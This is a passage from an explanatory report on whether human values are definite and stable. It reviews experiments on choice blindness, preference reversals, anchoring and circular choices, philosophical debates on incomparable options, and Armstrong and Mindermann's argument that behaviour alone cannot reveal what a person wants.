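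If this is right, people should become more committed to a cause after taking a small step towards it, and sometimes they do. In one well-known case, people were much more likely to put a big, ugly sign in their front yard if someone had earlier asked them to display a small sign with a similar message. But sometimes people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad. Benson-Tilsen mentions both findings and admits that the hypothesis is hard to test.

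Benson-Tilsen's account also lacks a rule for choosing between interpretations. Infants pay special attention to snakes without clearly fearing them, while perhaps 40 per cent of adults say they are afraid of snakes. Benson-Tilsen suggests that people may interpret their early attention as a sign that snakes are dangerous. But they could just as well conclude that snakes are good to eat. Infants also pay special attention to human faces, and most people don't come to see faces as threats.

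Experiments on choice blindness show that people interpret choices they never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes gave them the face they had rejected, using a second card hidden behind the visible one (the researchers' *Choice Blindness summary*, 2011). Participants often failed to notice the swap and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. According to The Psychologist, these reasons were as detailed, emotional and confident as the ones they gave for real choices.

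The effect extends beyond faces. Verywell Mind's *Choice Blindness in Psychology* describes a later experiment in which researchers altered people's answers to questions. Participants detected only 22 per cent of the changes, and more than 90 per cent of participants accepted and defended at least one altered answer.

Some participants may have noticed that the faces were swapped and been too polite to say so, though Johansson told The Psychologist's research digest that interviews afterwards confirmed the effect. The choices were also easy to confuse, since an independent group had judged the two faces equally attractive, according to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*. People may notice more swaps when they care more about the choice.

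A person can also make up a reason without adopting it as a goal. The Swedish group tested this in a 2014 paper, *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, by showing people the same pairs of faces again after the trick. The participants chose the faces they had originally rejected more often and rated them as more attractive. This supports Benson-Tilsen's hypothesis, because the participants' mistaken beliefs about their choices changed their preferences.

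Real choices also change preferences slightly. Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, asked 178 people to rate 100 snacks on a scale from 1 to 100, choose between 50 pairs of them, and then rate them all again. On average, the gap between the ratings of the chosen and rejected snacks widened by about 2 points. For example, someone who first rated crisps at 60 and pretzels at 58, and then chose the crisps, might later rate the crisps at 61 and the pretzels at 57.

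Chen and Risen pointed out in 2010 that such a gap can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose someone likes pretzels more than crisps but carelessly rates them too low. They still choose the pretzels because they like them more, and they rate them more accurately the next time. Choosing the pretzels then seems to have made the person like them more, although only the rating has changed. Lee and Holyoak simulated people with stable preferences and careless ratings, and found that careless rating could not account for their results.

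The timing of the change doesn't fit Benson-Tilsen's hypothesis well. If people inferred their preferences from their choices, the gap between their ratings of the chosen and rejected options should widen after the choice. Lee and Holyoak asked two of their three groups to rate the snacks while they were choosing, and the gap had already widened by 4 points in one group and 6.5 in the other. It then shrank to about 2. The 6.5 may be too high, because in that group the higher-rated snack counted as the choice. Lee and Holyoak suggest that people begin with imprecise estimates of how much they like things and refine them when a choice is close. People may therefore form some preferences while making a choice and others by looking back on it.

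If Benson-Tilsen is even partly right, Ruth's history matters too. She may have started listening to the radio because she was exhausted, decided after some years that she was someone who loved quiet evenings, and become one. It would then be wrong to say she was only tired. The edited Ruth would also keep interpreting herself. After a year of working until midnight, she might conclude that she cared about work most, even if the edit had not changed her feelings about it.

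### A common measure of value

Many neuroscientists who study choice think that the brain converts different motives into a common measure. A person choosing between a concert and a dinner must compare them, and a single scale would make that possible. The main evidence is that many neurons, including many in the orbitofrontal cortex (behind the forehead and above the eyes), become more or less active as the value of an option changes. *Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment* also proposes a general signal, roughly an estimate of how well things are going given everything the animal knows and plans. The essay suggests that predicting this signal may occupy about a fifth of the extended striatum in rodents.

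Such a signal would make Ruth more like the agent with a utility function, but it would not give her a fixed objective. The salt lever went from repulsive to attractive overnight, so its place on any common scale must have changed too. Ruth could perfectly preserve the mechanism that calculates her values and still get different results once it stopped receiving signals of fatigue.

In *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex (or Anywhere Else in the Brain)*, Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv (2021) doubt that the brain normally calculates such values. Neurons that seem to track value may be responding to something else that varies with it. People can also make many choices by simple rules that need no overall score, such as buying the brand they recognize. And a brain can learn which actions to take without learning how much anything is worth. Suppose that whenever Ruth turns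 on the radio at nine and feels better, she becomes a little more likely to turn it on the next night. She becomes more likely to choose the radio over other things she might do at nine, but she doesn't learn how much money she would give up to keep it.

The dispute is hard to settle by watching what people do, because someone who has learned good habits will often choose as if they had compared values on a scale. Hayden and Niv's argument concerns what the brain does by default, so people may still work out a value when a question requires one, as Lee and Holyoak's participants did when they had to give each snack a number. Ruth may therefore have no settled answer to how much her evenings matter until she has to decide whether to give them up.

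## Experiments on the consistency and stability of human preferences

If people often work out how much they value something only when they have to, their answers should depend on how they are asked. Psychologists and economists have tested this for decades, usually with small bets, because they can vary the prize and the chance of winning separately. Other researchers have studied how people's broad values change over the years.

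### Choosing and pricing

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets, each made up of a safe bet and a long shot. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. On average the two bets were worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. From each pair, the students picked the bet they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

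Of the 173 students, 127 asked a higher price for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. This is inconsistent, because someone who prefers the safe bet shouldn't ask more for the long shot. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but asking more for the safe bet, was rare, and 144 students never made it. The students who reversed rated their preferences as just as strong as the consistent students did, so they weren't indifferent between the bets.

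Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people choose between bets and price them in different ways. To price a bet, people start from the amount they could win and reduce it to allow for the risk, but they don't reduce it enough. As a result, they overprice an unlikely $16 much more than a nearly certain $4. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, so they give more weight to the chance of winning.

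In a second experiment, 66 students named the highest price they would pay for each bet instead of the lowest price they would accept. They reversed less often, but 46 of them still made the expected reversal at a higher rate than the opposite one. In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money and could revise their answers after being reminded of their earlier ones. Six of them always reversed when they had chosen the safe bet, and five sometimes did.

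Random mistakes cannot explain these results. Suppose that students truly prefer the safe bet in a proportion p of cases, and that they sometimes make mistakes when choosing and sometimes when pricing. Lichtenstein and Slovic used the answers to estimate p × (1 − p), which cannot exceed 0.25, its value when p is 0.5. The estimates from the three experiments were 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, so no value of p fits. If p were 0.5, the two kinds of reversal should also be equally common, but in the first experiment the expected reversal made up 42.5 per cent of all answers and the opposite one 3.1 per cent.

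Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students from the third experiment and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more gave in only after hearing how someone could exploit them with a "money pump", a series of trades that each look acceptable but together lose money. The last two insisted that their answers reflected how they really felt.

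A transcript released by Lichtenstein and Slovic shows how a money pump would work. One student chose a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600. His final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. If he would pay those prices as well as accept them, the experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet, which he preferred, and buy that back for 400. The student would then have lost 150 points and own neither bet, and the experimenter could start again. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said yes.

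Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, as reported in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. The economists Grether and Plott then ran the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They expected stronger incentives and stricter controls to eliminate the reversals, or at least shrink them, but the reversals persisted. They wrote that, taken at face value, such results suggest that people aren't maximizing anything even in very simple choices.

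That conclusion now looks too strong. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, found a way to price bets without asking anyone for a price. They gave 101 people repeated choices between a bet and sums of money from £4 to £12. If someone usually took the bet over £6 but usually took £8 over the bet, the bet was worth about £7 to them. The long shot was a 30 per cent chance of £40 and the safe bet a 70 per cent chance of £15. By this measure, the median value was £7 for the long shot and a little over £9 for the safe bet, and people chose the safe bet 83 per cent of the time when choosing between the two. Only 10 of the 101 had values that contradicted their direct choices. When Loomes and Pogrebna asked the same people for prices in the usual way, their preferences reversed as strongly as ever.

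So people's choices agree with one another fairly well, and so do their prices, but the choices don't agree with the prices. This would be a problem for anyone who tried to write down Ruth's values before her edit, because her choices and her prices would lead to different utility functions, even though each would accurately describe something she does.

In *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025) combined 812 estimates of people's attitudes to risk from 166 papers and found that these estimates also depend systematically on how researchers obtain them.

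### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports an experiment with 55 business students and six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first wrote down the last two digits of their social security number and said whether they would buy each product for that many dollars. They then named the most they would pay for each. They knew they might have to buy one of the products at a price they had agreed to.

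The fifth of students whose social security numbers ended in the highest two digits offered $56 on average for a keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16, although the digits have no bearing on what a keyboard is worth. Each fifth contained only about 11 people, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but the digits had a significant effect on the price offered for every product. Even so, more than 95 per cent of the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a rare wine than for an average one.

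The students may have been unsure what the products cost in shops, so Ariely and colleagues also tested something with no market price. They played a harsh 30-second sound through headphones to 132 people, mostly students, and asked whether they would hear it again for a payment. The payment was 10 cents for some people and 50 cents for others. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. People who had first considered 10 cents asked for 40 cents on average, and those who had first considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents. The difference persisted as they heard the sound again.

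Even whether people see an experience as good or bad can depend on the question they are asked first. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, read about a minute of Walt Whitman's poetry to a class and offered a 15-minute recital. Students whose social security number ended in an odd digit first said whether they would attend if paid that many dollars. Students with an even digit said whether they would pay that amount to attend. Both questions were on the same sheet, so everyone could see that chance had decided which one they answered. Afterwards, 49 per cent of those who had considered paying said they would attend for free, compared with 9 per cent of those who had considered being paid.

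Ariely and colleagues explain these results by supposing that people have a range of acceptable prices instead of a single one. A buyer might be willing to pay anything from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. If she is first asked about $25, she could accept or refuse that price for either wine. But once she has agreed to pay $25 for the average wine, she can't sensibly refuse to pay the same for the better one. Her first answer was partly an accident, and her later answers are consistent with it. Something similar happens in choice blindness, where people come to prefer a face they only believe they chose.

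A student who would have offered far more for a keyboard if her identity number had been different had no fixed price in mind. This finding also weakens some of the usual evidence for definite preferences. Economists often infer such preferences from people's sensible responses to changes in price or quality, but these students would have responded sensibly too. Their answers may have been orderly only because they remembered their previous answers and avoided obvious contradictions.

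But the digits hardly affected which of two similar products the students valued more, partly because the descriptions made it clear which wine was supposed to be better. Comparisons between very different products were less consistent. On average, all five groups offered the most for the keyboard, but the group with the lowest digits offered slightly more for the chocolates than for the trackball, while the group with the highest digits offered more for the trackball. Some of this is probably chance, since the groups were so small.

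Ruth's values could have the same structure. She may be certain that she would sooner give up the radio than talking to her daughter, although there is no fact about how many evenings of radio a phone call is worth. She should also be careful about who asks first. If the company that runs her program asks what she would pay to be rid of her fatigue, she may start to see her quiet evenings as a symptom, whereas she may start to treasure them if it asks how much it would have to pay her to give them up.

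### Circular preferences

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. It can't describe someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Preferences without such circles are called transitive.

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky published an experiment that became the standard evidence that people's preferences can be circular. He used five gambles in which a bigger prize came with a smaller chance of winning. In present-day versions, the first gamble gives 7 chances in 24 of winning $28, the next gives 8 chances in 24 of winning $26.60, and so on down to 11 chances in 24 of winning $22.40. Someone choosing between neighbouring gambles might ignore the difference of one chance in 24 and take the bigger prize. Between the first gamble and the last,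 the difference is too big to ignore, so they might take the better chance. They would then prefer each gamble to the next, but the last to the first.

Tversky presented each pair of gambles to each participant 20 times, and the participants didn't always make the same choice. He counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it more than half the time. By this measure, some people preferred gamble A to B, B to C, and C to A.

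Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that a person's majority choices between pairs of options can form a circle even if the person's preferences never do. They describe a student who meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her a choice of two out of three places. She chooses the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two thirds of the time. She teaches in a different building each day and always picks the nearer place, so her ranking is consistent on any given day. The circle that makes her seem irrational appears only when the student combines her choices across days.

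The adviser's only goal, a short walk, stays the same all week. Someone who recorded only where she met her student would think she had no stable preference.

We can still detect some people whose preferences really are circular. Suppose another adviser chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time and B over C 90 per cent of the time. If his ranking varies but is consistent each time he chooses, he must prefer both A to B and B to C at least 80 per cent of the time, so he should choose A over C at least that often. If he does so only 70 per cent of the time, no mixture of consistent rankings can explain his choices. For any such mixture, the share of choices for A over B, plus the share for B over C, minus the share for A over C, can't be more than 1. For this adviser it is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. For the adviser who walks to the nearest place it is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

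A person's observed shares can also break this rule by chance, just as 20 tosses of a fair coin seldom give exactly ten heads. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested whether the violations were larger than chance would normally produce. Tversky had selected eight people from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to circular choices. Six of the eight broke the rule, but only one did so by a statistically significant amount.

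Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not selected in this way. Each student made 818 choices, covering Tversky's gambles at modern prices, a second set of cash gambles, and a set whose prizes included sandwiches and film rentals. This gave 54 sets of results, one for each student and type of gamble. The choices fitted the rule perfectly in 23 of these and broke it significantly in only two, both from the same student. The test detected about 77 per cent of simulated people whose choices broke the rule, so it would probably have found more violations if large ones were common.

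They also reanalysed 107 sets of data from earlier experiments, which each combined the answers of many people. Only four showed a significant violation, about as many as chance would produce. This is weaker evidence, because combining people's answers can hide circles as well as create them. If half of a group preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and the other half had the opposite preferences, each option would win half the time and the group would pass the test.

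A single person with circular preferences can pass too. Suppose a third adviser prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but chooses wrongly a third of the time. His shares are the same as those of the adviser who walks to the nearest place. To tell them apart, the student would have to offer all three pairs on the same day. The choices of the adviser who wants a short walk would never form a circle. The third adviser's choices would form one a third of the time, because there are 8 chances in 27 that he makes no mistakes and 1 in 27 that he makes three, which gives the reverse circle.

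The 2011 method doesn't use this information. Birnbaum (2011) points out in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that the method assumes people draw at random from a mixture of preferences each time they choose. Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six replications of Tversky's task in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* and reached a different conclusion. They fitted a model in which people compare gambles one feature at a time and can have either circular or consistent preferences. It described most individuals very well, and many of them made circular majority choices that the model predicted. The adviser's case shows that circular majority choices don't prove circular preferences. But shifting rankings can produce a circle in either direction, so an explanation that predicts the direction deserves some extra credit.

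Circular choices that run mostly in one direction shouldn't be given too much weight as evidence of circular preferences, because noise can also favour one direction. Loomes and Pogrebna imagine 100 people who value a safe bet and a long shot at the same sum, and who are equally likely to choose either one. They are less certain about the value of the long shot. When offered a slightly larger sum instead, each person has a 27 per cent chance of keeping the long shot but only a 7 per cent chance of keeping the safe bet. A person can then choose in a circle by taking the long shot over the money, the money over the safe bet, and the safe bet over the long shot. The chance of this is 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 12.6 per cent. The chance of the opposite circle is 0.5 × 0.07 × 0.73, or about 2.6 per cent. An experimenter who counted 12 circles one way and 3 the other would conclude that they weren't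 random, though nobody's underlying preferences were circular.

Most people in these experiments therefore seem to have consistent preferences at any given moment, though a minority may not. But if Ruth favours the edit in the morning and opposes it at night, she could pass the test and still not know which of the two rankings to keep. A lasting goal behind both, like the adviser's wish for a short walk, would help her decide, but nothing in these experiments guarantees that she has one.

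### Which inconsistencies people call mistakes

Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews suggested that people disagree about whether an inconsistency needs fixing. In 2022 Nielsen and Rehbeck tested this more carefully with 110 participants. They first asked participants which rules they wanted their choices to follow. Some were standard rules of rational choice, such as transitivity, and others were opposites of these, included to check whether people would agree to anything. The participants then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had picked, they were shown the conflict and could change the choice, drop the rule, or leave the conflict alone.

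Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the results. People accepted the standard rules 85 per cent of the time and the opposite rules 10 per cent of the time. Their choices conflicted with standard rules they had accepted in 468 cases. They changed the choice to fit the rule in 218 of these, dropped the rule in 59 and left 191 unresolved. When their choices conflicted with the opposite rules, they dropped the rule more often than they changed the choice.

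When Bayle and colleagues looked at each of the six standard rules separately, however, they found clear evidence of this difference for only two. These were transitivity and the rule that an extra option you don't want should not affect your choice among the rest. For example, someone who prefers soup to salad shouldn't switch to salad because the restaurant also has fish. They tested the second rule again with 451 Americans online and got the same result, though the effect was smaller. People did not clearly treat violations of the other four rules as mistakes. One of these was independence, roughly the rule that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery should not change which one you prefer.

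The remaining rules may be harder to understand, as Bayle and colleagues suggest, so people may not notice when they break them. Or people may understand the rules and not care. In either case, an engineer who removed every inconsistency from Ruth's preferences would correct some things she regards as mistakes and others she doesn't.

### Values over the years

A person can stay committed to honesty for life even if the price they would pay for a keyboard is arbitrary. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz uses "values" more narrowly than this report does, to mean broad guiding principles such as equality, wealth and tradition. His model arranges them in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting values on opposite sides. Concern for other people is opposite power and success. Openness to change, which includes curiosity and adventure, is opposite conservation, which includes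 obedience and respect for tradition. Foad, Maio and Hanel (2021) note in *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter* that evidence from more than 80 countries supports the model.

Psychologists have mostly treated these values as stable, at least over short periods, but the values do change. According to Foad and colleagues, one longitudinal study found that students came to care less during college about extrinsic values, which depend on external rewards. Older people tend to value conservation more and openness less than younger people do. Part of that difference could be generational, since people who are now 70 grew up in different conditions from people who are now 20.

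People's values change more if they have been through more life-changing events, and age makes little difference once researchers take those events into account. When people come to care more about one value, they usually come to care slightly more about its neighbours on the circle and less about the values opposite it. Someone who becomes more ambitious may also want more power and care a little less about equality. This pattern suggests that editing one of Ruth's values might also change others, if the conflicts between values come from how the mind works. If they come instead from limits on time and energy, an emulated person who never tired might escape some of them.

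Stability can mean several things here. A group's average may stay the same while its members swap places. Or everyone may become more traditional while the people who were most traditional at 20 are still the most traditional at 60. Psychologists measure this second kind of stability with a rank-order correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps their place in the group. But Ruth wants to keep the order of her own priorities, not her place among other people, and even that can be hard to read from a questionnaire. Suppose she rates honesty 6 and wealth 2, and ten years later she rates them 7 and 3. Both ratings have risen, but each is as far from her average as before. She may care more about both, or she may just be using higher numbers.

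People of all ages also seem to think they have finished changing, which Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson described in 2013 as the "end of history illusion". In one of their studies, as Foad and colleagues recount, some participants reported how much ten basic values had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much those values would change over the next ten. The first group reported more change than the second group predicted.

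This alone doesn't show that they underestimated how much they would change. The people looking back may have exaggerated how much they had changed, because they relied on memory. A modest prediction can also be reasonable when someone doesn't know which way they will change. Suppose a person rates tradition at 5 and thinks that in ten years the rating is equally likely to be 3 or 7. Their best single guess is 5, which looks like a prediction of no change, though they expect to change by 2. Foad and colleagues add that the study measured only the size of the changes, so it can't show which values rose, which fell, or whether they conflicted.

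Foad and colleagues asked 934 people across four studies to rate the same values for their past, present and future selves. In the first study, 124 students used a scale from −1 (opposed to their own values) to 7 (supremely important). People saw their values as changing over time, including in the future. But the changes younger participants expected did not follow the conflicts on Schwartz's circle, though older people may have been more aware of those conflicts. A student may expect to care more about both success and equality, without expecting a trade-off between them. Similarly, when Ruth imagines herself without fatigue, she could easily picture the extra patience and leave out whatever it replaces.

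The values people expected to hold in the future also helped predict what they intended to do, even after Foad and colleagues accounted for their present values. So a person's plans may already allow for some change, and Ruth may expect some of the ways she will differ in ten years.

The evidence gives Ruth reason to trust her broad priorities more than any exact price she puts on her evenings. But it comes from people whose lives mostly went on as before, with the same bodies and often the same friends and work. Their values changed more when their lives did, so some of the stability may have come from their circumstances. Medical treatments can change what people want much more suddenly, but those patients still have human bodies and mostly familiar lives. Nobody has studied a person who could permanently stop getting tired, run two copies of herself, or rewrite her sense of what matters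 in an afternoon.

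## What it means for values to be indefinite

People's answers about what they want depend partly on how they are asked. This may be because their values are indefinite and there is no fact about what they want, but it may also be because they don't know their own minds, want things that conflict, or have never ranked the options. In a 1984 afterword to a science-fiction novel, quoted in Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky wrote that "Our goals themselves are ambiguous." He thought that people are too quick to assume they know what they would like to happen and just can't express it clearly.

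### Four conditions

A person is ignorant of their values when a question about those values has an answer they haven't found. Someone may expect not to mind selling their parents' house, and then cry as they hand over the keys. The test for ignorance is whether more facts about the person as they already are would settle the question, without any new decision. In the salt experiment, for example, such facts would have settled whether the rats would want salt when they lacked it, long before they ever lacked it.

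A person's values are inconsistent when no single ranking of the options from best to worst fits all the comparisons they make. For example, a student in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment chose a safe bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot, so no ranking of the two bets fits both the choice and the prices.

A person leaves two options unranked when they neither prefer one nor regard them as equally good. We can distinguish this from indifference by slightly improving one option. Someone indifferent between two identical mugs will take the one with a pound coin in it, but a person torn between two careers will probably still be torn if one of them pays a pound more.

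Finally, there may be no fact of the matter about what a person values. This would be the case if two incompatible answers fit equally well with everything about the person's brain, their history and what they would do in any situation. Nobody can test this condition on a human being, so claims that it holds rest on argument. De Blanc's artificial corridor agent provides the clearest example. If it had had the goal of standing in the third of its four places, nothing in its code would have determined which of two places to prefer in the longer corridor.

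Values are indefinite only in this last case. People can be ignorant of their values only if there is a fact about what those values are. Contradictory values can also be definite, since the student who contradicted himself gave exact prices. So can preferences that leave some options unranked. Suppose the book-loving program also looks after chairs, and prefers one collection to another only if it has more of one thing and no less of the other. It doesn't rank 100 books and 10 chairs against 90 books and 20 chairs, and adding a book to the first collection doesn't change that. Its preferences are incomplete, but it can preserve them exactly by copying one line of code.

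### The small-improvement argument

Are people's preferences really incomplete, or do they only look that way? The best-known argument that some options have no ranking uses an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells. Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer (A) or as a clarinettist (B), and neither seems better. Now add a slightly improved legal career (A+), with a little more pay. The argument has three steps:

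1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B, because A+ is better than A. So A and B are not equally good, and neither is better.

No utility function can describe someone who prefers A+ to A but has no preference between A and B or between A+ and B. If A and B both get 50, A+ gets more than 50 and ranks above B. If B gets any other number, B ranks above or below A. The argument applies both to Raz's question about which career is better and to Ruth's problem, which is about what a person wants. Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, trace a similar argument about preferences back to the 1950s.

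One objection is that the person does prefer one career but doesn't know which. But suppose she thinks law is equally likely to suit her better by 10 units or worse by 10 units. The expected difference is 0, so by the standard theory a raise worth 1 unit should lead her to choose A+, just as the indifferent person takes the mug with the coin. If the raise doesn't move her, ignorance can explain this only if she also has no exact probabilities for how well law would suit her, and then the gap is in her beliefs instead of her preferences.

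### Incomparable, on a par or vague

Philosophers disagree about what the small-improvement argument shows. Raz concludes that the two careers are incomparable, so there is nothing more to say about which is better. He also thinks that refusing to compare can be part of valuing something. According to Andersson and Herlitz, he holds that certain relationships depend on people not treating them as exchangeable for money. If he is right, an engineer who gave Ruth an exact price for each phone call with her daughter would damage what she valued about the calls.

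Ruth Chang thinks that such options can be compared, and that besides being better, worse or equally good, one can be "on a par" with the other. Her argument compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a row of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with a very bad one. Mozart is clearly more creative than the bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang claims that if Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the row, the small difference between that sculptor and the next can't make the next one incomparable with him. Mozart must therefore be comparable with every sculptor in the row, including Michelangelo. But neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they aren't exactly equal, so they are on a par.

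The weak point is Chang's rule about small steps, which may fail in the same way as the rule that adding one hair to a bald man's head leaves him bald. That rule seems true, but anyone who applies it often enough will conclude that a man with a full head of hair is bald.

John Broome thinks that hard comparisons are vague, like baldness. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, he discusses a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose during the Second World War between staying in France with his mother and leaving for Britain to join the Free French. Leaving would definitely be better if the journey were easy and the student likely to be very useful, and staying would definitely be better if he would probably never arrive. The cases in between are borderline.

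Broome explains borderline cases with sharpenings, which are ways of making a vague word exact. One sharpening of "bald" might be "having fewer than 10,000 hairs", and another might set the limit at 20,000. A man is definitely bald if he is bald on every sharpening. In the same way, leaving is definitely better than staying if it is better on every sharpening of "better". In a borderline case, leaving is better on some sharpenings but not on others, so it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that leaving is better.

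Broome once had a general argument that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. It relied on the principle that if an option X is definitely not better than Y, but Y might count as better than X, then Y is definitely better. Luke Elson found a counterexample. Elson prefers large countries for holidays and otherwise doesn't care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. So Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, and France might count as better. But France isn't definitely better, because if it doesn't count as large, the two are equally good. Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions, though he thinks it may hold in ordinary cases.

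In his newer argument, the student makes two choices. On the first day he turns down a fairly safe journey and stays with his mother. On the second day only a more dangerous journey is available, and he takes it. He ends up with the dangerous journey when he could have had the safe one. If staying is incomparable with both journeys, each choice seems permissible by itself. On Broome's account, under every sharpening, either the safe journey is better than staying or staying is better than the dangerous journey, so one of the two choices was wrong, though there may be no fact about which.

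Chang denies that people who choose this way have made a mistake. In her chapter, someone picks interior design over banking, and later picks banking without the year-end bonus over design. This person has lost a bonus, but Chang thinks a rational life must leave room to change direction, even at a loss. She adds that vagueness is easy to settle by decree. People can agree to call a borderline bald man bald, and no question remains, but declaring that banking is the better career doesn't settle whether it is. Her point is persuasive about which career is better, but less so about which career a person wants, since deciding that you want something can help make you want it.

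Of these three views, only Broome's makes the person's values indefinite. If Raz is right about Ruth, it is a fact that she ranks neither her evenings nor her work above the other, and an edit that made her rank them would change her. If Chang is right, it is a fact that the two are on a par for her. She could choose one by committing herself to it, which Chang thinks would give her a new reason. If Broome is right, several exact rankings fit Ruth equally well.

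### Many readings of the same behaviour

Another argument casts doubt even on preferences that seem clear. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an AI system could work out what a person wants by watching them. They assumed that the system already knew what the person would do in every possible situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) divide the explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, assigns a number to each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. The planner, p, turns R into behaviour, π, and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes, so p(R) = π. The observer knows π and wants to find R, but for any R, some planner produces the same π.

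Suppose that Ruth always turns on the radio at nine when she could go on working. Three readings fit:

| Reading | Reward for the radio | Reward for work | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Ignores rewards and follows a fixed list of actions |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward |

The same method works for every other situation in Ruth's life. On the first reading she has never made a mistake, on the second she wants nothing, and on the third she always does what she least wants. Watching her for longer wouldn't show which reading is right, because all three predict the same behavior.

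Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Suppose the shortest description of everything Ruth would do takes a million bits. Any planner and reward function that fit her behaviour can be used to calculate it, so together they can't be much shorter than a million bits. Each reading in the table needs only the description of her behaviour and a few short instructions, such as "pick the highest reward", so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

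A sensible reading probably needs more information, because it has to specify which of Ruth's actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For the students who wrote down their identity numbers, it would have to specify how far the digits distorted each price, for wine and for chocolates. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this information goes beyond the behaviour itself, because judgements about what counts as irrational vary between cultures, within a culture and even within one person. They offer this as a conjecture, since nobody has an exact definition of a sensible reading.

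Even without the conjecture, it can be shown that simplicity is not enough. If we take any sensible reading, reverse every reward, and reverse the planner so that it aims for the opposite of what it is given, the behaviour stays the same and the description is longer by only about two minus signs. One reading of Ruth is that she loves her daughter and sometimes fails her when tired. An almost equally simple reading is that she hates her daughter but is so bad at acting on it that she phones nearly every evening and is usually kind.

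*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two theories in physics always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one you use. With theories of a person's values, the choice matters a great deal, because an engineer who accepted the second reading would try to help Ruth by making her crueller.

### What else could settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns what an observer can infer from behaviour. It shows Ruth's values to be indefinite only if nothing apart from her behaviour could determine what they are.

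Armstrong and Mindermann don't think inferring values is hopeless. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. The result applies to human observers too, so people must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. One might be that somebody who is upset about missing a phone call didn't mean to miss it. With a few such assumptions, an observer might be able to infer the rest from behaviour. But a different set of assumptions could lead the observer to infer different values for Ruth, so someone still has to explain why one set is right.

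Looking inside the brain could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, and she calls instead of folding. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he holds the tens. Her call fits both explanations. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could show whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose.

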